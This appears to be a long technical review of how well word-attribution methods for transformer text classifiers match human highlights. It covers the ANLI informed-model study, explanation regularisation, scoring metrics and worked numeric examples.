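The example scores "dull" by the size of its effect on the output and ignores the direction. The word presumably lowers the probability of "positive", so a signed method would give it a negative attribution. If it is the only such word, its score in the uninformed model becomes −0.30, the lowest of all. "Superb" then ranks above all four unhighlighted words, and "acting" ranks above three and ties with one, so the AUC rises from 0.69 to 7.5 / 8 = 0.94. The informed model stays at 1.00, so the gap in AUC shrinks from 0.31 to 0.06, although neither model has changed. The gap in Pearson correlation falls from 0.55 to 0.27.

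Signed attributions fit how people made the highlights. Annotators marked reasons for the label, and leaving "dull" unmarked does not mean that they ignored it. With absolute values, a model can raise its alignment score by becoming less sensitive to evidence against the label. In the example, two of the 2.5 points the informed model gains in AUC come from pairs that involve "dull". A model that gave "dull" no weight would score even higher but would probably do worse on mixed reviews.

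Attention and rollout cannot make this distinction. As *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) points out for image classifiers, rollout estimates what each part of the input contributes regardless of which label has the highest score. Rollout would give the same scores for "positive" and "negative", while integrated gradients on the two labels' probabilities would give scores with opposite signs. Researchers comparing all the methods on equal terms have to use absolute values. Mihaila instead discards negative scores before selecting the top words. Reporting both versions is useful for signed methods, because a lead that appears only with absolute values may come from how the models treat opposing evidence.

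### Words split into several tokens

Attribution methods score tokens, so the scores must be combined when a word that people could highlight spans several tokens. Suppose the tokenizer, the program that splits the text, divides "superb" into two pieces with attributions of 0.15 and 0.10 in the uninformed model. Their sum is 0.25, which gives the AUC of 0.69 from above. Their maximum, which Mihaila uses, is 0.15 and gives an AUC of 0.63. Their mean is 0.125 and gives an AUC of 0.56.

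Adding the scores of a word's pieces is the natural choice for integrated gradients and SHAP, whose attributions sum to a difference in the output, but it can favour long or rare words, which have more pieces. The researcher should remove the start marker and similar tokens before computing shares, since nobody could have highlighted them. Kancharla found that rollout often gave high scores to these tokens and to punctuation. If the tokens are left in, a model that puts more attention on the marker will seem to give every word less weight.

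### Different methods, different attributions

The choice of method can matter more than any of these details. For the uninformed sentiment classifier on film-review snippets, Ferreira and colleagues got an AUC of 35.6 with top-layer attention, 27.9 with rollout and 59.0 with ALTI, where 50 is chance. According to rollout, the classifier ranked unhighlighted words above highlighted ones in most pairs, whereas ALTI showed it ranking the highlighted words higher in most pairs.

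Mihaila compared twelve standard methods on BERT classifiers by token F1. On film-review snippets, whose test highlights came from two human annotators, scores ranged from 0.133 for rollout to 0.350 for two methods that combine attention with gradients. The ranking was different on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. LIME and SHAP were among the better methods on film reviews (0.347 and 0.330) but had the two lowest scores on HateXplain (0.290 and 0.276). Grad-CAM scored 0.234 on film reviews but had the best score on HateXplain, 0.396. No single method can therefore serve as the standard for measuring how human-like a model is.

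Some disagreement is unavoidable because the methods define importance differently. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. If the inputs rise from 0 and 0 to 1 and 3, integrated gradients attributes the whole change to the first input, which stays smaller throughout the rise. The Shapley value gives each input half, because the output stays at 0 until both have risen. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

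Other disagreements look more like errors. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on artificial texts with random labels, so that no word or position carried any information. They made ten copies of each model and applied six attribution methods. The top-ranked token should have been spread evenly, but every combination of model, method and dataset showed a pattern that chance could not explain. In ModernBERT, the plain gradient had a strong tendency to rank the first positions highest, while integrated gradients tended to rank full stops above commas. Such biases can make a model look more human-like than it is, for example if a method gives high scores to the end of a text and reviewers tend to put their verdict there.

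Using the same method for both models only partly removes this problem, since the patterns also depended on the model and the random seed. It is also risky to pick the method whose results look most sensible. Kancharla preferred integrated gradients to rollout and SHAP partly because it highlighted words such as "wonderful" and "engaging". That may be reasonable for debugging, but this comparison tests the match with human judgement, so that match can't also be used to choose the method. Mihaila's own method, a small network trained on highlights to turn attention weights into word scores, increases this risk. It had the highest F1 on all three datasets, but a method that has learned what people highlight could make even an uninformed model look human-like. The choice should rest on evidence of faithfulness, and a finding that holds for several global methods deserves more trust than one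 that depends on a single method.

### Retraining the same model

In *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026) measured how much chance in training changes a model's attributions. They trained 200 copies for each task with different random seeds, which controlled the order of the training texts, the neurons temporarily switched off during training and the starting values of the final classifier. They kept only the copies with equivalent accuracy and the texts that all of these copies labelled alike. They computed the attributions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer. They then correlated each copy's attributions with the average of the other copies' attributions.

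In the easiest task, ten-word sentences contained either "John" or "James", and the name determined the label. The correlation was close to 1, because the copies all relied on the name. In a second version, a random word replaced "James", so the models could recognise one class only by the absence of "John". They still labelled every text correctly, but the correlation for that class dropped to about 0.7. In two realistic tasks, explanations were more stable for telling astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than for telling French news reports from opinion pieces. Loncour and colleagues suspect that distinctive vocabulary makes the abstracts easier to explain consistently.

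Equal accuracy therefore does not guarantee equal attributions, especially when no single word determines the label. This is probably true of many neutral pairs in natural language inference, which are neutral because something is missing. A difference between one informed and one uninformed copy may be due to chance alone. If the alignment score varies between seeds with a standard deviation s, and the researcher trains n copies of each model, the standard error of the difference is about s · √(2/n). With s = 0.05, it is 0.07 for one copy of each and 0.018 for fifteen, the number that Ferreira and colleagues trained. Here s measures variation in the alignment score, which can be stable even when attributions shift among the unhighlighted words.

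Attributions also change within a single training run. Dhayalkar trained two small models for five passes through the data and compared the word rankings after each pass. The changes became smaller early on, and Dhayalkar's rule placed the start of the stable phase at the third pass in every run. That number means little, because the rule uses the median change within the run as its threshold and will pick the third pass in any five-pass run where the changes shrink steadily. Researchers should still compare the informed and uninformed models at a similar stage of training, especially if one needed more passes to learn its task.

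### When the alignment scores disagree

In the worked example, every score favours the informed model, but the scores can disagree. Suppose Model C gives "dull" 0.40, "superb" 0.28, "acting" 0.26 and each remaining word 0.02, while Model D gives "superb" 0.50, "dull" 0.14, "but" 0.13, "plot" 0.12, "A" 0.06 and "acting" 0.05. Model C has the better AUC, 0.75 against 0.50, because only "dull" outranks the highlighted words. Model D has the better average precision, 0.67 against 0.58, because its top-ranked word is highlighted. Their Pearson correlations are almost the same, 0.48 and 0.50. AUC weights mistakes equally anywhere in the ranking, while average precision gives more weight to the top.

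The difference grows when highlights are rare. Ferreira and colleagues note that AUC can be too optimistic in this case, and also report average precision and recall at k. For example, in a 500-word review with 30 highlighted words, a model might rank 30 unhighlighted words first, then all the highlighted ones, then the rest. Each highlighted word ranks above 440 of the 470 unhighlighted words, so the AUC is 0.94, but average precision is 0.32 and recall at 30 is zero.

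Scores based on a selection depend on how many words the researcher selects. Mihaila used the average highlight length in each dataset: three words for film-review snippets, nine for hate speech and fifteen for a set of ungrammatical sentences. With three words, the informed model in the worked example could reach a token F1 of only 0.8 despite its perfect ranking, because the third word must be wrong. Fifteen words covered nearly all of many ungrammatical sentences, so the twelve standard methods found between 88% and 100% of the highlighted words, and their F1 scores differed by only 0.033. A fixed number can hide real differences between models. Selecting as many words as people highlighted in each text avoids this.

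In Mihaila's results, the network trained on highlights had the best F1 on hate speech and on ungrammatical sentences, but some gradient-based methods had a slightly better AUC on both. Part of such a discrepancy can come from how a researcher combines texts. Mihaila pooled the words of all texts before computing the AUC, which ranked words from different texts against each other. If importances are expressed as shares, the average word has 0.17 in a six-word sentence and 0.01 in a hundred-word text, so the pooled ranking would partly reflect length. Computing the score for each text and then averaging avoids this. A fair comparison also requires scoring both models on the same texts. Like Mihaila, many researchers score only correctly labelled texts, and if the informed model labels more of them correctly, its average may include harder cases. The simplest remedy is to use only the texts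 that both models label correctly.

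## The importance-alignment study and its explanation-informed models

Prasad and colleagues trained models that read human explanations, then computed those models' word importances. They used these importances as a human reference and scored ordinary models against them. In effect, they assumed that the importances were more human-like than an ordinary model's, but they did not test this. The 2020 version covers six transformers. The final version, presented in November 2021 at BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting neural networks, adds two simpler networks and a reference from three experts.

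### Explanations from people who had fooled a model

The texts and explanations come from ANLI, a dataset of natural language inference examples. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a short passage and a label and asked them to write a sentence, called the hypothesis, that a model would misjudge. Workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt. They had five tries in the first round and ten in each of the two later rounds. Those who succeeded wrote why the model had probably failed. For the development and test sets, other people also had to confirm the label.

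Prasad and colleagues chose ANLI because its workers explained both why the label was right and why the model got it wrong. In one example, a goose runs onto a rugby field and the crowd chants its name. The hypothesis is that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. The worker explained that people who chant a name must think they know it, and suggested that the word "believe" had made the statement look ambiguous to the model.

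The explanation therefore mentions words that should decide the label alongside a word that may have misled the model. Prasad and colleagues could not separate the two kinds of word, so they used the absolute value of each attribution, which they computed with integrated gradients. If the word "believed" really did mislead a model, the model would score higher for giving it a lot of weight, because the worker predicted that. The score therefore measures agreement with people's expectations of models as well as with their own reasons for a label.

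The workers were also describing other models. Nie and colleagues used BERT-large as the opponent in the first round and sets of RoBERTa models in the second and third. Prasad and colleagues reply that most explanations express general expectations and contain little about any particular model.

The researchers trained five copies of each transformer on SNLI, MultiNLI, a version of the fact-checking dataset FEVER, and ANLI. They then scored each model only on the ANLI examples it labelled wrongly, because people had explained only examples that fooled a model. Each model was therefore scored on a somewhat different set of examples, and the scores reveal little about how a model weighs words when its label is right.

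### Three stand-ins for human judgement

The overlap reference gives a token in the passage or hypothesis a score of 1 if the explanation contains it and 0 if not. One ANLI passage describes the Mexican journalist Roberto Javier Mora García and mentions his assassination. The hypothesis is "Another individual laid waste to Roberto Javier Mora Garcia." The worker explained that someone who was assassinated must have had another person "lay waste" to him, and that the model probably didn't recognise the phrase. The rule rightly marks "laid" and "waste", but it also marks "was", "a", "to" and "the", which the explanation happens to contain. It misses "assassination" and "individual" because the worker wrote "assassinated" and "person".

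Leaving out very common words would remove some of these false marks. *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference* (2021) did this when it used the same overlap rule to turn written explanations into training targets. The change doesn't help when an explanation paraphrases the text. For the hypothesis "The Lamppost was stationary", a worker wrote "Lampposts don't typically move", which shares no whole word with the hypothesis or the passage, so whether the rule finds a match depends on how the model's tokenizer splits "lampposts".

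Prasad and colleagues introduced the informed-model reference to capture such links. They added the explanation to the input and trained a model to make two judgements at once: which of the three labels is correct, and whether the explanation belongs to this example or to another. That gives six possible answers. The training set had 19,043 examples, in which each sentence pair appeared once with its own explanation and once with a randomly chosen one. For each architecture they trained three such models and computed integrated gradients again:

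reference = |IG_m′(passage, hypothesis, explanation, label)|,

where m′ is the informed model. Only the scores for the passage and hypothesis enter the comparison, since an uninformed model has no explanation tokens to compare.

Both references make errors. In an example about a dessert recipe, Prasad and colleagues found that overlap missed "marshmallow", which was important given the explanation. The informed model gave high scores to "sure" and "will", which people would probably not consider important. They recommended trusting only conclusions that hold for both references.

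The third reference consists of words that three experts marked in 60 examples. Prasad and colleagues had at first decided against direct marking because they thought most people would find it easier to explain themselves in sentences than to guess which word, if blanked out, would change a model's prediction most. Of the three references, the expert marks are the most similar to the highlights in other datasets, but 60 examples is a small sample.

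### Subtracting the score for a random explanation

A model's scores can match a reference for reasons unrelated to what the explanation says. If the model always gives the second token a high score, an informed model with the same architecture will too. If it gives "the" a high score, it will match the overlap reference whenever the explanation contains "the". Prasad and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation with each explanation replaced by an unrelated one, and subtracted the new result from the original.

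For each example i, they computed the Pearson correlation rᵢ between the uninformed model's attributions and the reference. Averaging correlations directly gives a biased result, so they applied the Fisher transform, arctanh, before averaging and reversed it afterwards:

A = tanh[ (1/N) · Σᵢ arctanh(rᵢ) ],  ΔA = A − A_R.

N is the number of examples, and A_R is the same average with random explanations. The transform stretches the scale near 1, so strong correlations count for more. For example, correlations of 0.9 and 0.1 average 0.50 without the transform and 0.66 with it.

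If one example's correlation is 0.28 with the matched explanation and 0.10 with a random one, the transform turns these into 0.2877 and 0.1003. The difference is 0.1873, which tanh converts back to a correlation of 0.185. Subtracting after the reverse transform, as in the formula above, gives 0.18, so the order makes little difference for correlations this small.

### The scores

The table shows the average scores from the 2020 version, before and after the correction, along with each uninformed model's accuracy on ANLI, where guessing would give 33%.

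| Model | Overlap, raw | Overlap, corrected | Informed model, raw | Informed model, corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 48% |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.21 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 50% |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 52% |
| BERT-large | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 | −0.02 | 49% |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 55% |
| ELECTRA-large | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 58% |

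RoBERTa-large's raw overlap is almost as high as BERT-base's, but a random explanation already gives RoBERTa-large about 0.17, so only 0.04 of its score depends on what the worker wrote about that example. After the correction, most of the raw agreement with the informed models disappears for every architecture, with BERT-base keeping 0.11 of its 0.33.

All the corrected overlap scores except ELECTRA-large's were statistically significant. Against the informed models, only the three base versions' scores were significant, and RoBERTa-base's score of 0.02 is too small to matter in practice. In the final version, BERT-base also had the highest score against the expert marks, at 0.39. These results are now mainly of historical interest because the transformers date from 2018 to 2020, and even the best of them got about four in ten of these examples wrong.

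Prasad and colleagues pointed out that the base version of each architecture usually scored higher than the large version. In a regression on the expert marks, BERT-large scored 0.115 lower than BERT-base, and the drops for RoBERTa and ELECTRA did not differ significantly from that. Measured by overlap, BERT's drop was only about 0.03.

Later work partly supports the pattern. In *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023) trained 16 transformers on two sentiment datasets and one of common-sense questions. They compared the words each model relied on with those highlighted by 744 people, who had chosen the labels themselves. With attention rollout, larger models matched the highlights significantly less well on all three datasets. With layer-wise relevance propagation, larger models matched significantly less well on only one dataset, and significantly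 better on the common-sense questions. The effect of size thus depends on the attribution method, and Prasad and colleagues used only one.

They also concluded that a model's accuracy does not predict its alignment score. Among the six transformers, the correlations were −0.03 for overlap and −0.08 for the informed-model reference, neither significant. The final version also includes InferSent, an older recurrent network, and a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. With these included, accuracy on ANLI correlated significantly with the overlap score (0.39) and the expert score (0.42). Without the bag-of-words model, the correlation with the expert score fell to −0.04. Including a very weak model can thus make accuracy and alignment appear linked even if accuracy does not predict alignment among the stronger models.

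### The circularity of the informed-model reference

Using an informed model's attributions as a human reference assumes that reading explanations makes a model weigh words as people do. A comparison of informed and uninformed models is supposed to test that assumption. If the comparison used this reference, the informed model would be compared with itself and would get a correlation of 1, whatever words it relied on.

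A low correlation between the two models doesn't show which is closer to people either. Let r_UI be the correlation between the uninformed and informed models' scores on the same tokens, and r_IH the correlation between the informed model and people. The correlation between the uninformed model and people must then lie in the range

r_UI · r_IH ± √[ (1 − r_UI²) · (1 − r_IH²) ].

BERT-base's raw correlation with its informed counterpart was 0.33. If the informed model's correlation with people's word weights were 0.9, the uninformed model's could be anywhere from −0.11 to 0.71, so the informed model would be closer to people. If the informed model's correlation with people were only 0.14, the range would be −0.89 to 0.98, and the uninformed model could be much closer to people or much further away. Informed models are therefore a useful reference for judging other models only once other evidence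 has shown that they match people well.

The expert marks provide some discouraging evidence on this. The informed models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.14 with the expert marks. The overlap rule, a simple word search that involves no training, reached 0.24, so it was a better substitute for the experts than the neural networks that had read the explanation. The two references had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with each other.

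The informed models' 0.14 isn't directly comparable with BERT-base's 0.39, so the gap doesn't show that reading explanations made the models less human-like. One figure is a rank correlation and the other is based on Pearson correlations, and 0.39 is the best result among eight models. A fair test would score the informed and uninformed versions of each architecture against the expert marks with the same measure on the same examples.

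Even then, the models would differ in several ways besides the explanations. The uninformed models learned from four datasets and chose among three labels, while the informed ones learned from a small part of ANLI and chose among six answers. A controlled comparison would need a third model, trained on the same small set of ANLI pairs without explanations.

The random-explanation baseline only partly fills this gap. It compares the same informed model when given the right explanation and when given a wrong one, so it removes any similarity that doesn't depend on the explanation's content. A positive corrected score means that the right explanation moves the informed model's importances towards the uninformed model's, not that either set has moved towards people's. Each architecture was also scored against informed models of its own kind, so BERT-base's 0.11 and RoBERTa-large's 0.01 measure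 agreement with different references.

### What the informed models had to learn

Deciding whether an explanation belongs to an example can be very easy. The explanation about the assassinated journalist contains his full name, and almost no randomly chosen explanation would. A model can solve most such cases by checking for shared names and topics, without identifying which words determine the label.

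Researchers had already found this problem in a similar task. BERT's original training included judging whether one piece of text followed another or came from a different document. In *ALBERT*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) argued that this mixes an easy question, whether the topic is the same, with a harder one, whether the texts form a coherent sequence. A model trained on the task learned to recognise the topic, but did no better than chance at telling whether two consecutive passages were in the right order. To fix this, Lan and colleagues took the wrong examples from the same document as the right ones.

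The same solution would work here. ANLI has about 15 examples per passage, so where workers explained several hypotheses about one passage, the wrong explanation could come from another of those hypotheses. The right and wrong explanations would then often both match the input's names and topic, and the model would have to connect the explanation to the particular hypothesis. With random explanations, the task rewards attention to words that the explanation shares with the input. That makes the informed-model reference more like the overlap reference for reasons unrelated to human judgement, although the low correlation between the two references suggests the effect was limited.

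The explanation may also receive importance that would otherwise go to the input, especially if it reveals the label, as the explanations in e-SNLI usually do. ANLI's instructions described the neutral label as "neither definitely correct nor definitely incorrect", and one worker's explanation begins with nearly the same words.

The informed models' accuracy suggests that the stronger ones relied heavily on the explanations. The informed RoBERTa-large chose the right answer from six options 74% of the time, while the uninformed version chose the right label from three options 55% of the time. If half of the test items had random explanations, as in training, and the informed model was right on no more than 55% of those, it must have been right on at least about 93% of the items with matched explanations. Prasad and colleagues interpret the high accuracy as a sign that the explanations helped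 the models, but it could equally suggest that the models had little need for the original text.

A related error occurs with models that generate text. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) describes a model that is translating into French, has written "Le chien est" and is about to write "noir". Integrated gradients assigns most of the importance to the French words already written, because they help predict the next one. These scores describe that single step correctly but are a poor guide to how the prompt influenced the translation. Similarly, an informed model's attributions may correctly show that it used the explanation, while the remaining scores on the passage and hypothesis show little about which of their words a person would find important.

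The explanation probably reduces the importance of some input words more than others, which can change the correlation, whereas an equal proportional reduction would not. A word becomes partly redundant when the explanation repeats it, so the model may rely less on exactly the words that the worker considered important. The matching task has the opposite effect, encouraging the model to rely on words that the input and explanation share. Which effect is stronger may differ between architectures. BERT-base had the least accurate informed version (45%) and the highest corrected score against it. RoBERTa-large and ELECTRA-large had the most accurate informed versions (74% and 75%) and scores of 0.01. This would fit the idea that models that make better use of explanations depend less on the input, but BERT-large is an exception, with 49% accuracy and a score of −0.02.

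### Questions left for later studies

Prasad and colleagues suggested repeating the study with other attribution methods, finding better ways to convert written explanations into word scores, and separating reasons for the label from reasons for the model's mistake. They also wanted to know whether the training objective and the type of training data affect alignment.

Later researchers followed up some of these points, mostly without measuring word importances. *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?* (2023) compared only the accuracy of three versions of T5, a text-generating model: one without explanations, one given them as part of the input and one that had to generate them along with the label. Including explanations in the input significantly improved accuracy on CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions whose explanations earlier researchers had considered noisy.

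*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) provided better human explanation data. Its dataset, LIVENLI, has ten explanations for each example, all from people explaining their own labels. The researchers used these explanations to help GPT-3 predict how people's labels would vary. With ten explanations per example, the overlap rule could produce graded reference scores instead of yes-or-no marks.

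Ferreira and colleagues compared the attributions of informed and uninformed copies of the same model. They trained the informed copies with explanation regularisation. These copies labelled new texts from the text alone, so no explanation in the input could distort the attributions.

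## Training a model's attributions to match human highlights

Explanation regularisation penalises a model during training when its attributions differ from human highlights. The penalty acts directly on one attribution method's scores, so a better match on that method alone doesn't show that the model has changed how it uses words.

### One training step

The training loss is

L = L_cls + λ · L_expl.

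When top-layer attention is the guided attribution, Ferreira and colleagues compute the explanation loss L_expl as a mean absolute error:

L_expl = (1/n) · Σᵢ |aᵢ − tᵢ|,

where aᵢ is the attention weight of token i and tᵢ is its target, which is 1/k for each of k highlighted tokens and 0 for the rest.

Take "A dull plot but superb acting" again, with "superb" and "acting" highlighted. Suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.70 and its attention weights, in the order of the words, are 0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.15. The classification loss is −ln 0.70 = 0.36. The targets for "superb" and "acting" are 0.5 each, so the explanation loss is (0.05 + 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.25 + 0.35) / 6 = 0.20. With λ = 1, the total is 0.56. The training program then moves every parameter θ slightly in the direction that lowers this total:

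θ ← θ − η · (∇L_cls + λ · ∇L_expl),

where η is the learning rate and ∇ stands for the gradient.

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see if only the attention weights can change. The network produces them by applying a softmax to raw scores s₁, …, sₙ, and the derivative of the penalty with respect to one raw score is

∂L_expl/∂sₖ = aₖ · (gₖ − Σⱼ aⱼgⱼ),

where g is 1/6 for a word with too much attention and −1/6 for a word with too little. The derivative is 0.04 for "dull", −0.05 for "superb" and −0.03 for "acting". Training subtracts these values, so "dull" loses attention and the highlighted words gain it. With an exaggerated learning rate of 5, one step raises "superb" from 0.25 to 0.32 and "acting" from 0.15 to 0.17, and lowers "dull" from 0.30 to 0.24. The explanation loss falls to 0.17.

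This calculation does not require the probability of "positive" to depend on "superb". The method relies on the two losses sharing the same network, in the hope that updates that change the attention also change how the model reaches its label.

### Early results from human judges and accuracy tests

In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) asked people to judge the result of training with human highlights. They compared two convolutional networks, which are an older design that scans text for short word patterns. Each network computes a vector for every sentence in a film review and labels the review from a weighted sum of these vectors. Only one network had human highlights to help it learn the weights.

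Crowd workers compared the two networks on the 166 reviews that both had labelled correctly. For each review, they saw two copies, each with one network's three top-weighted sentences highlighted, and chose the copy whose sentences better supported the label. Workers preferred the informed network's sentences for 43.47% of the reviews and the uninformed network's for 20.48%, and rated the two as equal for 36.14%. In the published examples, the uninformed network tended to select plot summary, while the informed one selected verdicts such as "the performances are absolutely breathtaking".

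These judgements measure plausibility, but in this design the weights also limit what the network can use. The network computes each sentence's vector separately, so a sentence with a weight of zero contributes nothing to the label. The same isn't guaranteed for a word with zero weight in a transformer's top-layer attention, because the lower layers have already mixed information between words. In the few reviews that both networks mislabelled, Strout and colleagues also found that the informed network tended to select sentences that supported the wrong label. The uninformed network selected more sentences that supported the right label, which could have alerted a reader to the mistake.

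In *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Stacey, Belinkov and Rei applied the idea to BERT and the full e-SNLI training set. Their penalty is the squared difference between the start marker's top-layer attention and the target, averaged over the H heads they chose to train:

L_expl = (1/H) · Σₕ Σᵢ (aₕᵢ − tᵢ)².

Training three of the twelve heads worked best. Over 25 seeds, accuracy rose from 89.77% to 90.17% on the SNLI test set and by 0.8 to 0.9 points on MultiNLI, which was not part of the training data. Accuracy did not improve on ANLI. Human highlights for neutral pairs cover only the second sentence, so the researchers used the words of the written explanation as targets for those pairs. This encouraged the model to attend to both sentences.

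The trained heads matched the highlights much better than before. Token F1 on the second sentence rose from 49.83 to 69.13, and on the first sentence from almost zero to 56.85. In the layer below, which had no penalty of its own, the share of attention on the first sentence also rose, from 31.1% to 54.8%. This suggests that the training affected more than the targeted heads, but both measurements use attention, and Stacey and colleagues did not check whether another attribution method gave the same result.

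Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, compared versions of explanation regularisation that combined three sources of guided attributions with six ways to measure the distance from the highlights. They tested how well the models labelled new data. On the sentiment snippets used for training, no version was significantly more accurate than the uninformed model. Several did better out of domain. With attention as the guided attribution and mean absolute error as the distance, accuracy rose from 92.07% to 94.75% on restaurant reviews and from 89.83% to 96.17% on long film reviews. These are averages over three seeds, and the uninformed model's accuracy on the long reviews varied widely (standard deviation 6.79 points).

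Joshi and colleagues also replaced the highlights with general lists of sentiment words and marked every listed word in each text. Out-of-domain accuracy was often about as good as with highlights made for each text. On long film reviews, accuracy was 95.83% with the word lists and 95.50% with the highlights when input-times-gradient was the guided attribution. The gains therefore may not depend on human judgements about particular sentences. The study measured task performance and did not test whether independent attributions had moved towards the highlights.

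Some researchers, like Mihaila, use the highlights to train a separate network that selects words. In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) train such a network together with the classifier. Their loss also compares the classifier's performance on the whole text with its performance on the selected words alone and on the text without them. These terms push the classifier to depend on the selected words, which a penalty on attention does not do directly. But the match with highlights measures the selecting network's choices, not the classifier's own attributions.

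### High scores from the trained attention itself

The largest recent improvement comes from Supervised Rational Attention, which Eilertsen and colleagues introduced in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*. They trained BERT on HateXplain with a squared-error penalty on one attention head in a middle layer. The penalty applied only to posts labelled offensive or hate speech, since normal posts have no highlights. With λ = 10 and five seeds, the head reached an IoU F1 of 0.539, compared with 0.130 for the attention of an earlier BERT model trained without highlights. Its token F1 was 0.651, compared with 0.497 for the earlier model.

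The penalty applied to only one of BERT's 144 heads, and both scores for the new model come from that head. The scores show that the head learned to predict highlights for new posts, but they don't show that the rest of the model relies on those words. When Eilertsen and colleagues trained each of the twelve heads in that layer in turn, IoU F1 varied only from 0.528 to 0.551. Since any of these heads could learn the match so easily, it is weak evidence about how the whole network reaches its labels.

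The earlier BERT model is also a loose comparison. When the researchers trained their own BERT without the penalty, the same head scored an IoU F1 of only 0.019. The improvement over this model is even larger, but there was no reason to expect a single head to resemble human highlights without the penalty.

The other measures are less favourable. The area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the ranking of all the words, was 0.753 with the penalty and 0.778 for the earlier uninformed BERT. Deleting the words with the most attention lowered the predicted label's probability by 0.417 on average in the new model and by 0.447 in the earlier one, so by this test the new model depended slightly less on them. Keeping only those words favoured the new model, which became slightly more confident, while the earlier one lost some confidence.

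A better check would use an attribution method that played no part in training. The researchers report no such check for their own method, but they reproduce results for older models that Mathew and colleagues had trained on HateXplain with and without a penalty on attention. These results include attributions from LIME, which was not used in the training.

| Model | Attribution | Token F1, uninformed | Token F1, informed |
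|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | attention (guided) | 0.369 | 0.506 |
| Recurrent network | LIME (independent) | 0.386 | 0.407 |
| BERT | attention (guided) | 0.497 | 0.411 |
| BERT | LIME (independent) | 0.468 | 0.452 |

For the recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, the guided attention score rose by 0.137 and the LIME score by 0.021. If LIME is accurate, most of the improvement in attention did not reflect a change in the words that mattered to the output. BERT's LIME score fell slightly, but so did its guided attention score. The penalty apparently failed to bring BERT's attention closer to the human highlights, so this row is weak evidence about the effect of successful training. The differences between the LIME scores are also small, and the comparison does not include variation between runs for the older models.

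### Six attribution methods and fifteen copies

Ferreira and colleagues designed their experiment around this problem. They trained a BigBird model, a transformer that can read long texts, on 6,920 film-review snippets from the sentiment treebank, using highlights from the rule that selects phrases with strong sentiment scores. They guided one of three attribution methods at a time: top-layer attention, attention rollout or input-times-gradient. They trained fifteen copies under each condition. After training, they computed all three attributions for every model, along with ALTI and two versions of DecompX, which were too slow or needed too much memory to use in training.

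The usual joint training used λ = 1.0, which gave the lowest classification loss each time among the three values tried (0.6, 1.0 and 1.4). The table shows the average AUC, as a percentage, on snippets that the models had not trained on. Chance is 50, and bold marks the guided attribution.

| Training | Attention | Rollout | Input-times-gradient | ALTI | DecompX | DecompX with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
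| Uninformed | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 57.5 | 58.5 |
| Joint, attention guided | **78.6** | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| Joint, rollout guided | 37.0 | **28.7** | 50.8 | 60.2 | 57.4 | 58.6 |
| Joint, input-times-gradient guided | 44.6 | 27.6 | **53.8** | 61.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 |

Guiding attention raised its score from 35.6 to 78.6. DecompX with the classification head, which traces each word's contribution all the way to the label, stayed at about 58.5, and the scores for rollout and input-times-gradient hardly changed. Only the attention score therefore suggests that the model learned to weigh words much more as people do.

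ALTI is a partial exception, rising from 59.0 to 64.5. The increase is about six times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. ALTI uses the attention weights of every layer, including the one the penalty trained, which may explain some of the increase. But rollout also uses those weights and did not change. A modest real effect is possible, though it would be far smaller than the effect on attention.

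The ranking of the words can change even if the AUC stays the same. To check for this, the researchers correlated the rankings of informed and uninformed copies for the same text and attribution method. For the independent methods, these rankings correlated about as strongly as those of two uninformed copies.

The results were similar on 50 new short reviews of local businesses. The researchers marked the highlights in these reviews, partly by correcting drafts from a language model. Guiding attention raised the AUC for attention from 51.9 to 69.7, while the AUC for DecompX with the classifier went from 59.5 to 59.1.

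### How the top layer can satisfy the penalty alone

A small invented network with two layers shows how this can happen. The penalty applies only to the start marker's attention in the second layer. In the first layer, the positions of "superb" and "acting" each give 0.9 of their attention to "but" and 0.1 to themselves. In the second layer, the start marker gives half of its attention to "superb" and half to "acting". The penalty is zero and the second-layer attention has a perfect AUC, yet most of the information it collects from those positions came from "but".

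Under rollout, the most important word is "but", which nobody highlighted. Its information reaches the start marker through the two highlighted positions. After averaging with the identity matrix, the vectors at those positions are each 0.45 "but" and 0.55 the original word. The start marker takes 0.25 from each position and keeps 0.5 of itself. "But" therefore gets 2 × 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.225, while "superb" and "acting" get 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.1375 each.

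Each layer adds the result of its attention to the vector that is already there, so the start marker can collect the evidence for its label in the lower layers. By the last layer, changing the marker's attention may make little difference to the answer. This fits the measurements of Ferreira and colleagues, who computed attributions separately for each layer and found that guiding attention had improved the match with human highlights only at the top.

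The loss on top-layer attention does send gradients to the lower layers, because their output determines the top layer's weights. It contains no term for which words those layers attend to. With rollout, R = A⁽ᴸ⁾ · … · A⁽¹⁾, the product rule adds such a term for every layer:

∂R/∂θ = Σₗ A⁽ᴸ⁾ · … · (∂A⁽ˡ⁾/∂θ) · … · A⁽¹⁾.

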